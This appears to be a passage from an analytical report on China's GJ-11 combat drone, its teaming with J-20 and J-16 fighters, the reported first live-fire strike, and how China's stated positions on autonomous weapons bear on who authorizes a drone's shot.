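The air force released the short film *Mengyuan* (梦远) on 11 November 2025, its 76th anniversary. Part of it shows a GJ-11 flying with a J-20 and a J-16D, an electronic warfare aircraft based on the J-16 fighter. The drone's call sign is "Xuanlong 08" (玄龙, "mysterious dragon"). According to EurAsian Times, CCTV called this the first time the air force had displayed crewed-uncrewed teaming.

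Other scenes show a J-20 launching an air-to-air missile and a ground launcher firing an HQ-20 anti-aircraft missile, according to UAS Vision's *China’s Stealthy GJ-11 ‘Mysterious Dragon’ Appears on TV*. UAS Vision treats these as parts of one operation, but they may equally be separate events edited together, as is normal in an anniversary film. The published accounts don't mention the GJ-11 firing anything.

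Wang Ya'nan, the editor of *Aerospace Knowledge*, thought the formation footage probably came from an air drill. If so, the flight would have been for training and not only for publicity. He suggested that the GJ-11 could either fly armed reconnaissance ahead of the J-16D and J-20 or cover them as a wingman. He did not say who would give the drone its orders in either role.

Asia Times went further, taking the radio exchanges in the film as a sign that the aircraft share a secure data link and suggesting that the J-20 "could direct" the GJ-11. But a voice on the radio is not evidence of a data link that carries orders to a drone. Drone operators on the ground commonly talk to pilots through a radio on the drone, answering to its call sign. The J-20 pilot could have been talking to somebody in a command cabin, or the film's makers could have added the voices afterwards.

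### One seat or two

CCTV showed more flying in November 2026, with footage of the GJ-11 alongside J-16s and, in separate scenes, J-20s, according to UA.News' *China adds drone simulations to pilot training*, which summarises a *South China Morning Post* article. Newdick (2026) also reports in *China Lifts The Veil On Its GJ-11 Mysterious Dragon Stealth UCAV* that Beijing was publicising the drone's teaming with both fighters.

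The aircraft in the 2025 film and the 2026 footage were probably single-seaters. No published account of either mentions a second seat. They all call the aircraft a "J-20", which is the single-seater's name but can also mean the whole family. A two-seater would have been newsworthy, because the J-20S had been public since 2024 and journalists had been linking it to drones even before then. Confirming the number of seats would require checking the canopies frame by frame.

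If the J-20s in the film were single-seaters, the air force has published footage of a drone flying with the single-seat J-20 but none of a drone flying with the two-seat J-20S. This is only weak evidence against the claim that the second seat is there for controlling drones, because the air force may have few J-20S aircraft or may not want to show what they do.

The J-16 and J-16D both have two seats, so directing a drone from a rear seat would not require a J-20S. The J-16D in the 2025 formation carried a second crew member, whose normal job is jamming. Nobody has reported that this person also directed the GJ-11.

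### What a formation flight proves

Flying a ten-tonne drone near crewed fighters is an achievement, because the drone has to keep to its position and timing and the pilots have to trust it not to turn into them. But the drone can stay in formation by following a route loaded before take-off, or with an operator on the ground making corrections, so the J-20 pilot needs only to know where it will be.

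The table sets out what a viewer would have to see before drawing stronger conclusions.

| What a viewer sees | What follows from it |
|---|---|
| A drone and a fighter in formation | Their routes are compatible |
| The fighter's pilot talks to the drone's call sign | Somebody answers for the drone, possibly on the ground |
| The drone changes course after an order from the fighter | The fighter's crew can give it tasks, directly or through a ground operator |
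| The drone does the same while its ground link is off | The fighter can command it without the ground |
| The fighter's crew approves a shot and the drone then fires | The crew held release authorization on that occasion |

Going by published descriptions, the air force's footage shows what the second row describes, but nothing beyond it. Even the third row would be hard to establish from an edited film, because a cut from a pilot speaking to a drone turning makes the two events look connected even if they weren't.

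CCTV went further, saying the GJ-11's appearance in the 2025 film marked the air force's official entry into a new model of crewed-uncrewed operations. That description could fit every arrangement in the table, including one in which the fighter never sends the drone an order.

### The strike as CCTV told it

CCTV reported the GJ-11's first live-fire attack mission on 9 November 2026. Its reporters had visited an unnamed air force unit and met Shi Xiaoran and Fu Ting, two of the first women the air force has itself trained as drone operators. They had converted to the GJ-11 in five months. According to CCTV News' *攻击-11首次实弹攻击，首发命中！细节揭秘* (2026), the two worked with their comrades and scored a hit with the first round (首发命中).

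Shi said that cloud was in the way that day, and for a time she thought they might have to land with the weapon still on board. After another circle they found the target, launched and hit it. The "first round" was therefore the first weapon fired, not the first pass over the target.

The Ukrainian and Romanian summaries disagreed on whether Shi or the drone found the target and fired, and her original words also help to settle this. She gave no subject for the verbs "find" (找到) and "launch" (发射), as Chinese allows. The last person she had mentioned was herself, so the natural reading is "I" or "we". Software could still have helped to find the target, but nothing she said suggests that the drone decided to fire.

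CCTV said that operators in the command cabin send instructions throughout the flight to adjust the angle at which the aircraft flies, and that a training session there usually lasts more than six hours. CCTV did not mention the cabin when describing the strike, but it described no other place where the operators work, and it mentioned no fighter.

In the one GJ-11 strike that Chinese media have described, people on the ground controlled the drone. This doesn't show that a J-20S crew couldn't do it, because an air force firing a weapon from a new drone for the first time would probably choose the simplest arrangement, and a ground cabin is simpler than the back seat of a fighter. But no comparable event supports the claims that drones can be controlled from the J-20S's rear seat.

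CCTV named two operators for one drone and credited unnamed comrades. The fan-out formula assumes that a drone can fly for a while without attention, but operators who adjust a drone's attitude throughout the flight have little such time. A rear-seat officer could direct several GJ-11s only if software did most of Shi and Fu's work, or if crews like theirs stayed in the cabin and received tasks from the fighter.

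### What CCTV left out

CCTV did not give the place, date, target, weapon type, or the name or rank of whoever gave the order. China.com's *“玄龙”首次实弹攻击首发命中* (2026) acknowledges that officials disclosed no details of the mission, but concludes that the hit proved the whole sequence, from finding a target to destroying it, under combat conditions. Zhang Xuefeng said that the hit came in training. He also said that the drone achieved combat capability the moment its munitions struck, but one hit on an undisclosed target is weak evidence for that.

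Every account of the hit, Chinese or foreign, goes back to CCTV, and nobody outside the Chinese armed forces has confirmed it. There is no particular reason to doubt that a drone of this kind can hit something on a range. But without knowing what it hit, or from how far away, we learn little about how well it would do against a defended radar.

An earlier profile of Shi narrows the date slightly. Beijing Daily's *“玄龙”，首发命中* (2026) cites a March 2026 report in *PLA Daily*, the armed forces' newspaper, which described her as a complete outsider to drones a little over a year before. By March she could operate several types and had completed live munition drops. Those drops may have included the GJ-11 strike or involved another drone. The strike therefore took place between 2025 and early November 2026, possibly months before CCTV reported it.

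There are also hints about the type of weapon. Shi spoke of a single round and used the verb 发射, which suits a missile better than a bomb. *PLA Daily* used 投掷, which suits a bomb, for her earlier drops. Neither word is precise enough to be strong evidence. The cloud may be a better clue. Cloud blocks the laser that guides some bombs, but a satellite-guided bomb can fall through it onto coordinates the crew already has. Cloud nearly forced the crew to bring the round back, so the weapon probably needed a view of the target.

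There are at least two other explanations for the second circle. The unit's rules may have required someone to see the target before firing, or the range may have required it for safety. These explanations matter more for the question of control because, if a rule was the reason, the air force wanted a human to identify the target before release, at least on this mission. If the weapon was the reason, the crew would have had to wait regardless of the rule.

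### Who approved Shi's shot

Shi's account is the most detailed description of a Chinese drone strike from anyone involved, but it leaves the fifth step, release authorization, unclear. She said that they launched but not whether they could do so on their own judgement.

Shi's commander could have been in the cabin and given permission to fire once the target appeared. Headquarters could have approved the target before take-off, on condition that the operators found it. One of the unnamed comrades could have been responsible for clearing the shot, and a safety officer normally has a say on a live range too. Shi herself might have had the authority, although that seems less likely for a recently trained operator on a drone's first live attack.

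Shi expected to land with the weapon if the target stayed hidden, so the crew had an accepted way to abort. There was no mention of whether she could have called off the attack for another reason, such as a vehicle near the target.

Her training is consistent with her account. *PLA Daily* quoted her as saying she had completed more than a hundred hours on a simulator her unit developed before she touched the real equipment. The course went from basic control through emergencies to the use of weapons (武器运用), so the air force teaches ground operators to fire. No equivalent description of J-20S crew training has appeared.

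### The J-20 as "command node"

A plan from the same week gives the fighter more authority. In the *World Journal* article, Zhang Xuefeng describes a formation with the same three aircraft types as the 2025 film. The J-20 fights for control of the air and acts as the command node (指揮節點), while the J-16D jams. The GJ-11 flies deep into the enemy's air defences and first attacks early-warning, command and air-defence sites to open a way for the forces behind it.

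Zhang was describing how the aircraft would be used, not something the air force had demonstrated, and he did not specify the two-seat version. "Command node" is looser than "commander", because a node can pass on orders from elsewhere as well as issue its own. His remark still most naturally means that somebody in the J-20 gives the GJ-11 tasks. That would put target assignment in the fighter, but he said nothing about permission to fire.

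Fighters and drones can divide the work this way without the fighters being in charge. In a November 2025 discussion on Huanqiu, the website of the Chinese *Global Times*, Zhang described a similar plan for the navy. Fighters from the aircraft carrier *Fujian* would clear the sky so that drones from the *Sichuan* could attack targets on land and at sea. He did not describe the fighters as commanding the drones.

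### Fighters that give the drone its targets

A state-media programme of 11 November 2026 reportedly went further than Zhang. In its scenario, crewed fighters first drive off enemy aircraft and win control of the air, then tell the GJ-11 which important targets to attack. The source is Head Topics' *中国「GJ-11」無人機、有人戦闘機と連携し空中戦支援へ* (2026), an article on a Japanese news aggregator, and the original broadcast has not been found.

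The article is a poor substitute for the broadcast. Stray Chinese and Korean words in the Japanese text suggest machine translation, and its opening describes the scenario as under consideration. The verb it uses for the fighters' role, 指示する, can mean either pointing out a target or giving an instruction to attack it. Ten days earlier, Wang Mingliang had used the related Chinese term 目标指示 (indicating targets) for one of the rear-seat officer's duties, so the broadcast may have claimed no more than he did.

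Head Topics also describes footage of staff monitoring and operating the GJ-11 from a mobile command vehicle. The article says this shows a system in which humans make the final judgement, but that is its own inference, and it doesn't identify who would make that judgement.

If the scenario is accurate, it still has to fit with the command cabin. Suppose a J-20S crew has found the missile-guidance radar in the earlier example and wants a GJ-11 to destroy it. There are three fairly simple ways to do this:

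- **Through the cabin.** The crew sends the radar's position to the ground. An operator like Shi turns the drone towards it, finds it and launches, with permission from her own commander or from the J-20S.
- **Straight to the drone.** The fighter's data link carries the task to the drone's software, which plans the attack. The cabin watches and can step in.
- **By handover.** The cabin gives up control of the drone for part of the flight, and the rear-seat officer takes over everything, possibly including the launch.

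In all three arrangements, the fighter gives the GJ-11 its target. The first would need the least new equipment, because the crew could radio the target's position to the operators, who would control the drone as they do now. But it would depend on two links, one from the fighter to the cabin and one from the cabin to the drone, and an enemy could jam either. In its report on the ground-controlled strike, CCTV also called the GJ-11 a future loyal wingman, which suggests that the air force sees the first arrangement, or something like it, as a step towards the others.

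The order in which the aircraft arrive also affects how the drone gets its targets. In the reported scenario, the fighters are already overhead when the GJ-11 attacks, so their crews can look for targets. In one of Wang Ya'nan's suggestions from 2025, the drone goes in first. It would then have to get its targets mostly from the mission orders, the ground operators or its own sensors, and a rear-seat officer some way behind would see the battle largely through what the drone sent back.

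### Simulated wingmen

Fighter pilots have practised with drones in simulators. *PLA Daily* published at least two reports on this, but the original texts have not been found. The details below come from foreign summaries, so the Chinese verbs are again unavailable.

The earlier report, from December 2025, described a pilot in the Central Theater Command, one of China's five regional military commands, who fought a series of practice battles in a simulator with system-generated wingmen. According to UA.News, his opponents were service personnel operating real equipment thousands of kilometres away. Indian Defense News' *AI-Powered Loyal Wingmen Join Chinese Fighter Pilot Training* (2026) adds that the detailed battlefield images changed in real time.

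The later report, which foreign media picked up in November 2026, described a Southern Theater Command brigade that trains its younger pilots this way. The pilots fight repeated battles against several waves of targets under electromagnetic interference, with loyal wingmen in support. *PLA Daily* did not name the fighter but printed a photograph of one of the brigade's J-16s.

These reports are good evidence that working with drones has moved beyond test units, because an ordinary brigade does not usually spend its junior pilots' simulator time on something the air force has no plans to use. They are much weaker evidence that the pilot commands the drones. According to the summaries, the wingmen supported the pilot or interacted with him, which could mean either that he gave each drone its targets or that he fought beside drones that picked their own. Neither summary mentions a second crew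 member, even though the J-16 has one.

The summaries also don't mention who approved the virtual drones' shots. A simulator can easily skip approval and let the wingmen fire whenever a target comes into range, because nobody gets hurt and the aim is to train the pilot. If the pilot did have to approve each shot, the exercise would also have measured how much attention that takes during a fight. With jamming and several waves of attackers, that would be a much harder test than the American tablet trials. As far as the summaries show, *PLA Daily* has not published any such measurement.

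Global Times' *PLA Air Force pilots fly virtual fighters, join real-world counterparts in training* describes a separate Chinese training scheme, in which simulators for the J-20, J-16 and J-10C connect to real aircraft in flight. Human pilots on the ground fly the virtual fighters, so the scheme provides no evidence about commanding drones. Zhang Junshe, the commentator quoted in the article, thought that the flight data could help develop AI pilots and that AI-controlled aircraft could join the training later.

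### The Ninth Aviation Brigade

The evidence most closely tied to a J-20 unit concerns the Ninth Aviation Brigade, based at Wuhu in Anhui province. In June 2026 the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a research institute of the US Department of the Air Force, published a study of the brigade titled *9th Aviation Brigade Likely Validates Manned-Unmanned Teaming Combat Methods*. According to its summary, combat units began helping to test methods for crewed-uncrewed teaming as early as 2024.

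The summary's evidence for this brigade's involvement is a claim by a maintainer affiliated with it. He said his unit helped validate new combat methods for the J-20, including "MUMT coordinated penetration operations" (MUMT is short for manned-unmanned teaming). The institute thinks these operations were probably a way to suppress or destroy air defences ahead of other attacks, the job Zhang gives the GJ-11.

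A maintainer would know which aircraft flew and how often, and might know the exercise's name, but would be less likely to know who was allowed to fire which weapons. "Supported" could also mean anything from flying the missions to preparing aircraft for another unit's trials. The institute's title and summary both include the word "likely". Indian Defense News omits the word and reports the brigade's involvement as a finding, without mentioning the maintainer.

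"Coordinated" probably translates 协同, the mildest of the usual Chinese verbs, though that is a guess from the English. It would mean that J-20s and drones went through the defences as part of one plan. The drones could have followed routes set before take-off or taken orders from a ground cabin or a J-20. The summary does not identify the drones or specify whether real ones took part.

The Wuhu brigade's pilots were probably working out drone tactics in single-seat J-20s, unless a J-20S prototype joined them. The brigade was among the first to receive the J-20, and its reported work on these tactics goes back to 2024. The first known photographs of a J-20S in unit markings are from June 2025 and show a different brigade's markings.

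## What official Chinese texts require of the person who orders a strike

China's government has repeatedly said that people must keep control of weapons that use artificial intelligence. But its main papers on the subject neither require a person to approve each shot nor specify who must be in control. They are positions written for diplomatic talks, not air force orders on who may open fire.

### The five characteristics of 2018

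Most of these papers come from talks in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members have spent more than ten years discussing lethal autonomous weapons, roughly, weapons that choose and attack targets without a person's help. Members still disagree about the definition.

In December 2016 China supported a binding protocol on the use of such weapons, modelled on the one for blinding lasers. According to Lawfare, China's next paper, from April 2018, left out that support and described autonomous weapons very narrowly. China presented its definition at that month's meeting, as Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* records. *China's position on autonomous weapons* quotes the 2018 text, which China repeated almost word for word in 2022. The five characteristics are:

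- lethality, meaning that the weapon carries a large enough payload to kill
- autonomy, meaning that no human intervenes or has control during the entire task
- impossibility of termination, meaning that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started
- indiscriminate effects, meaning that it kills and maims whatever the conditions, scenario or target
- evolution, meaning that it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities, in the 2022 wording beyond what people expected

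A few days after submitting the paper, the Chinese delegation called for a ban. When the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2018) asked what the ban would cover, the delegation said China supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons but not on developing or producing them.

### "Unacceptable" and "acceptable" weapons

In December 2021 China submitted a broader paper, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications*, which covers the risks of military AI for strategic security, governance and ethics. A machine-written summary of the paper in AGORA, a database of AI policies, lists human oversight among its themes. The title of a 2021 article in The Next Web gives the main objection: *China's new AI policy doesn't prevent it from building autonomous weapons*.

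China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) is much more useful for the J-20S because it divides autonomous weapons into two groups. It proposes that countries consider prohibiting "unacceptable" weapons, those with all five characteristics, and again cites the blinding-laser protocol as a model. Countries would regulate "acceptable" weapons, which may be highly autonomous but "are always under human control".

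To be acceptable, a weapon must be one that people can suspend at any time, and it must comply with three principles of international humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of war. Distinction means attacking only military targets. Proportionality rules out attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain. Precaution means taking feasible steps to spare civilians.

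A weapon can fit neither definition. A drone that attacks only missile-guidance radars, but that nobody can recall, is not "acceptable", because people cannot suspend it, nor "unacceptable", because it does not kill regardless of target. The paper does not explain what countries should do about such a drone.

China also wanted each country to set its own measures for acceptable weapons, which leaves details such as who approves a shot to national rules. The UN issued the paper only in English, so it does not show whether "control" translates 控制 (*kongzhi*), the verb Zhang Xuefeng used in describing the rear-seat officer and wingman drones.

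### What officials have added since 2025

China's November 2025 arms-control white paper, in the Foreign Ministry's English text, calls for humans to take "the ultimate responsibility" and for human control of all relevant weapons systems "to prevent unauthorized actions". Neither phrase specifies who approves a shot. A commander can be responsible for a shot she never saw, and an action is authorized if headquarters approved it the day before.

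The Defence Ministry has taken the same position. On 11 March 2026 its spokesman Jiang Bin said that people must have control of all relevant weapon systems, according to China Daily's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). He was answering a question about reports that the US Department of War had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI, so he had little reason to discuss Chinese firing procedures.

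In May 2026, Meng Xiangqing, who led China's delegation to the Shangri-La Dialogue, a defence conference in Singapore, came closest to addressing release authorization. Global Times' *China opposes devt and use of lethal intelligent weapons* reports him as saying that "final decision-making authority over weapon systems" must remain in human hands. This could mean that a person decides on every shot, or that a person decides whether to send the drone and can overrule it later. Two weeks later, China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, returned to the more general wording. He told a UN meeting that relevant weapon systems should remain under human control at all times, according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026).

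### Three ways to organise the J-20S's strike

The 2022 paper is specific enough to apply to the example of a J-20S and two GJ-11s attacking a missile-guidance radar. The officer in the rear seat could approve each shot, could assign a target and let the drone choose when to fire, or could assign an area and let the drone choose targets in it.

The table assumes that she can send the drone orders directly and that its software does not go on learning in flight.

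| China's test | Officer approves each shot | Officer assigns a target | Officer assigns an area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No human intervention or control during the entire task? | No | No | No while she supervises; arguably yes if nobody does |
| Impossible to stop? | No | Only if the link fails and the drone attacks anyway | Only if the link fails and the drone attacks anyway |
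| Kills regardless of target? | No | No | No, if it attacks only listed kinds of target |
| Evolves beyond expectations? | No | No | No |
| "Unacceptable"? | No | No | No |
| "Acceptable"? | Yes, if the attack is lawful | Yes, if she can also call it off | Yes, if she can also call it off and the software identifies targets reliably |

**Approving each shot.** The left-hand drone finds the radar, and the officer looks at its pictures and approves the shot. Because she has intervened in the task, the drone lacks one of the five characteristics of an "unacceptable" weapon and cannot be classed as one. She can also stop the attack until the weapon leaves the bay. Whether she can stop it after that depends on the weapon. China can hardly mean that people must be able to stop every falling bomb, since ordinary bombs would fail that test, so "at any time" presumably applies to the drone.

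The officer assigns the drone a specific radar to destroy, and the drone fires when it reaches a good position. China's test does not require the drone to ask her again before firing. If a lorry full of civilians stops beside the radar in the meantime, the attack may no longer be proportionate, and she would have to notice this and call it off.

If jamming cuts the link to a drone that is programmed to finish an approved attack, nobody can suspend the drone, and it no longer meets the conditions for an acceptable weapon. The proposed ban would still not cover it, because it has only two of the five characteristics, lethality and impossibility of termination.

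The officer assigns the drone a valley and tells it to attack any missile-guidance radar there during the next half hour. The drone finds a radar, identifies it and fires. If she was following the drone on her display and could have stopped it, she had some control during the task. The drone is acceptable as long as its software can tell a missile-guidance radar from a weather radar.

It is less clear how China's condition applies when an officer could have stopped one drone but was busy with another. The condition requires that people be able to suspend the weapon, but not that anyone watch it. An officer could have a working abort button throughout an attack and not learn what the target was until after the strike. This is a realistic problem, because operators in Cummings and Mitchell's simulated strikes lost track of their drones.

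If the link fails and the drone keeps searching for targets, it has two of the five characteristics, lethality and impossibility of termination, and arguably a third, autonomy. The ban would still not apply to a drone that attacks only radars, because it does not kill regardless of target. Feihong says the FH-97A completes its attack "after human authorization", which would be close to this arrangement if the authorization comes before the drone has found a target.

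### Whether the rule ever requires approval of each shot

The 2022 paper contains no explicit requirement that a person decide on the shot. The phrase "always under human control" could be read to imply one, since a person who does not decide on the shot hardly controls the weapon. China has not defined "control" precisely enough to exclude this reading, but other parts of the paper make it unlikely. China wrote there that an acceptable weapon may have a high degree of autonomy, and that autonomous functions at "certain links" of the killing chain do not necessarily cause indiscriminate effects.

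China lists those links as observation, orientation, decision and action, the steps of the OODA loop. "Decision" does not separate assigning targets from authorizing weapons release, so it is unclear from the list whether China would accept software that does one but not the other.

The law of war could still require a person to check the target before a particular shot. Suppose the drone's software mistakes a weather radar for a missile-guidance radar once in ten attempts, and the officer could spot most of these errors from the drone's pictures. Letting the drone fire without showing her the pictures would be hard to reconcile with the principles of distinction and precaution. China's paper requires acceptable weapons to follow both principles, so it would indirectly require her check. That requirement would weaken as the software became more reliable.

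Gerald Mako, a researcher at Cambridge's Central Asia Forum, comes to a similar conclusion in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026). He thinks China's position is closer to keeping a person "on the loop", able to supervise and step in, than to requiring a person to approve every targeting decision. Mako describes China's standard as "meaningful human control", a common term in the wider debate, but the 2022 paper uses only the vaguer "human control".

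### The objection that the definition is narrow

Mako's main objection is that China would prohibit only weapons that meet all five criteria at once. The prohibition would not cover a wide range of other autonomous weapons, many of which he says China is developing. These weapons could fail to distinguish civilians from soldiers or to judge whether an attack is proportionate, especially in cluttered surroundings.

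The objection seems right. An armed force has little use for a weapon that it cannot stop and that kills regardless of target, and attacking regardless of target already violates the principle of distinction. A ban limited to such weapons would therefore require China to give up almost nothing. Even the drone in the J-20S example, hunting in a valley without a link to anyone, would fall outside the ban.

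Mako also thinks partial autonomy makes it harder to establish who is responsible. If the drone in the valley destroys a weather radar, the blame might fall on the officer who assigned the area, the headquarters that allowed such assignments, or whoever approved the software. The white paper's phrase about "ultimate responsibility" does not help choose among them. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges China, as a party, to review the legality of new weapons, but according to Mako, China reveals very little about these reviews.

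China gave several reasons for its approach in 2022. It said that much of the technology also has civilian uses, so a broader discussion would create more disagreement and make any result less likely. It argued that the convention does not aim to prohibit all conventional weapons, that autonomy helps weapons survive and adapt on the battlefield, and that general prohibitions could weaken countries' legitimate defences or their right to peaceful technology. It said that a highly autonomous reconnaissance drone raises no humanitarian concern if it has no autonomous role in killing.

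The convention's members decide by consensus, so a proposal that covers too much will probably fail, and a rule on weapons does not need to cover unarmed drones. These are reasonable grounds for limiting the discussion to lethal weapons, which China's first characteristic already does. They do not explain why a lethal weapon that nobody can stop must also be indiscriminate and self-improving before countries ban it. The argument about legitimate defence comes closer to explaining this, because it amounts to wanting to keep some of these weapons.

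China's *Working paper* (2025), submitted to the convention's members that November, makes the same point less forcefully by calling for a balance between "legitimate military security needs and humanitarian concerns".

### The review conference of November 2026

The convention's members had a chance to agree on something stricter at their Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Their expert group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript. Brazil, Austria and five other countries then proposed negotiations on rules that could limit machines' ability to kill without human control.

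That proposal failed. On 21 November, the conference gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear mandate to negotiate one.

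CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that activists blamed Russia and the United States in particular, but it does not cover China's arguments. China's recent votes suggest that it has avoided open opposition. Mako writes that China abstained in 2025, when 156 states backed a General Assembly resolution calling for work towards a binding instrument. In October 2026, 163 states voted for a resolution calling for negotiations. China was not among the five states that Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) lists as voting against it.

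The outcome fits what China had asked for a year earlier. China's *中国代表团在第 80 届联大一委关于常规武器的专题发言*, a statement to a General Assembly committee in October 2025, supported negotiating a binding instrument "when conditions are ripe" (在条件成熟时). Countries would first have to agree on the definition of the weapons and the scope of the rules. Two more years of expert work could produce that agreement or just postpone the dispute. Until then, the convention has no protocol specifying who must approve a shot by a drone that a J-20S crew commands.

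### Who gives Chinese pilots permission to fire

China's stated rule requires control by "human beings" without specifying who. Either a general in an underground command post or the officer in the rear seat would satisfy it. Which of them can authorize weapons release depends on how the air force distributes authority.

The Chinese air force traditionally relied heavily on ground-controlled interception, like the Soviet air force on which it modelled itself. A controller at a radar station watches both the fighter and its target, gives the pilot a heading, height and speed, and tells him when to begin the attack. The people on the ground see more of the battle than the pilot does and can reach senior commanders quickly, so it makes sense for them to give permission to fire too.

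Since the early 2010s the air force has tried to make its pilots less dependent on ground controllers. In its Golden Helmet contests, fighter pilots fight unscripted mock battles and choose their own tactics. A two-seat command aircraft fits this trend, because there is little point in putting a "mission commander" near the front if controllers on the ground make all the decisions.

Choosing tactics is different from deciding to open fire. Before take-off, the organisers of a contest have in effect given both sides permission to fire, and nobody launches a live missile. A pilot could be free to decide how to approach an enemy aircraft, when to turn on the radar and which missile to use, but still have to wait for a command post to allow the first shot.

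The level at which a strike must be approved probably depends on the situation. In peacetime, one missile fired over the Taiwan Strait could start a war, so senior leaders have a strong reason to keep the decision to themselves. Once a war has begun, asking them about each shot would be too slow, so they would probably approve categories of target and delegate the rest. A crew under attack may have standing permission to defend itself, as crews in many air forces do, but that permission would not necessarily cover sending a drone to attack a radar 100 kilometres away.

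### How the decision could leave the aircraft

Release authorization for the J-20S could plausibly rest with any of four holders. If the crew holds it, the rear-seat officer may be able to approve a drone's shot, although the air force could equally reserve this for the pilot or for whichever of the two is senior. If the formation leader holds it, the decision is made aboard the J-20S only when the leader is flying in it. If he is in another J-20, the rear-seat officer recommends a shot and waits for his answer.

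The order to strike could also come from an early-warning aircraft. It has a larger radar and more people to study what the radar shows, and it may be following several formations at once. Its crew could prevent two formations from attacking the same radar, or stop a drone from firing at a friendly aircraft that the J-20S cannot detect. But the aircraft's distance from the front would make its orders easier to jam.

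The last candidate is a command post on the ground, which can compare the target with intelligence that no aircraft carries. Ground operators already fly the GJ-11, so the command post could give them permission to strike without going through the J-20S, even if the officer in its rear seat had assigned the target.

The main argument against leaving the decision to a distant command post is the delay. Suppose, using invented times, that a mobile radar transmits for 40 seconds and then shuts down. The drone's pictures reach the J-20S after 5 seconds, and the officer aboard needs 15 seconds to check them. If she can approve the shot herself, she sends the order after 20 seconds. If she has to ask the command post, sending the pictures might take another 10 seconds, the duty officer's decision 20 and the reply 5, so she gets permission after 55 seconds, 15 seconds after the radar shuts down.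 A real command post would face the same problem with any target that appears briefly.

The air force could solve this by giving the rear-seat officer the authority. It could also keep the authority at headquarters and give permission in advance through the mission orders. The second option would appeal to commanders who are used to central control, because they would decide what is a legitimate target and the drone would not have to wait for permission.

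This arrangement works less well when the situation differs from what headquarters expected, for example if the enemy has moved its radars into a town. Somebody then has to change the orders during the flight, and that may have to be the J-20S crew if jamming has cut off the command post. The air force would have to decide before the mission whether the crew may approve new targets or must call the drones back.
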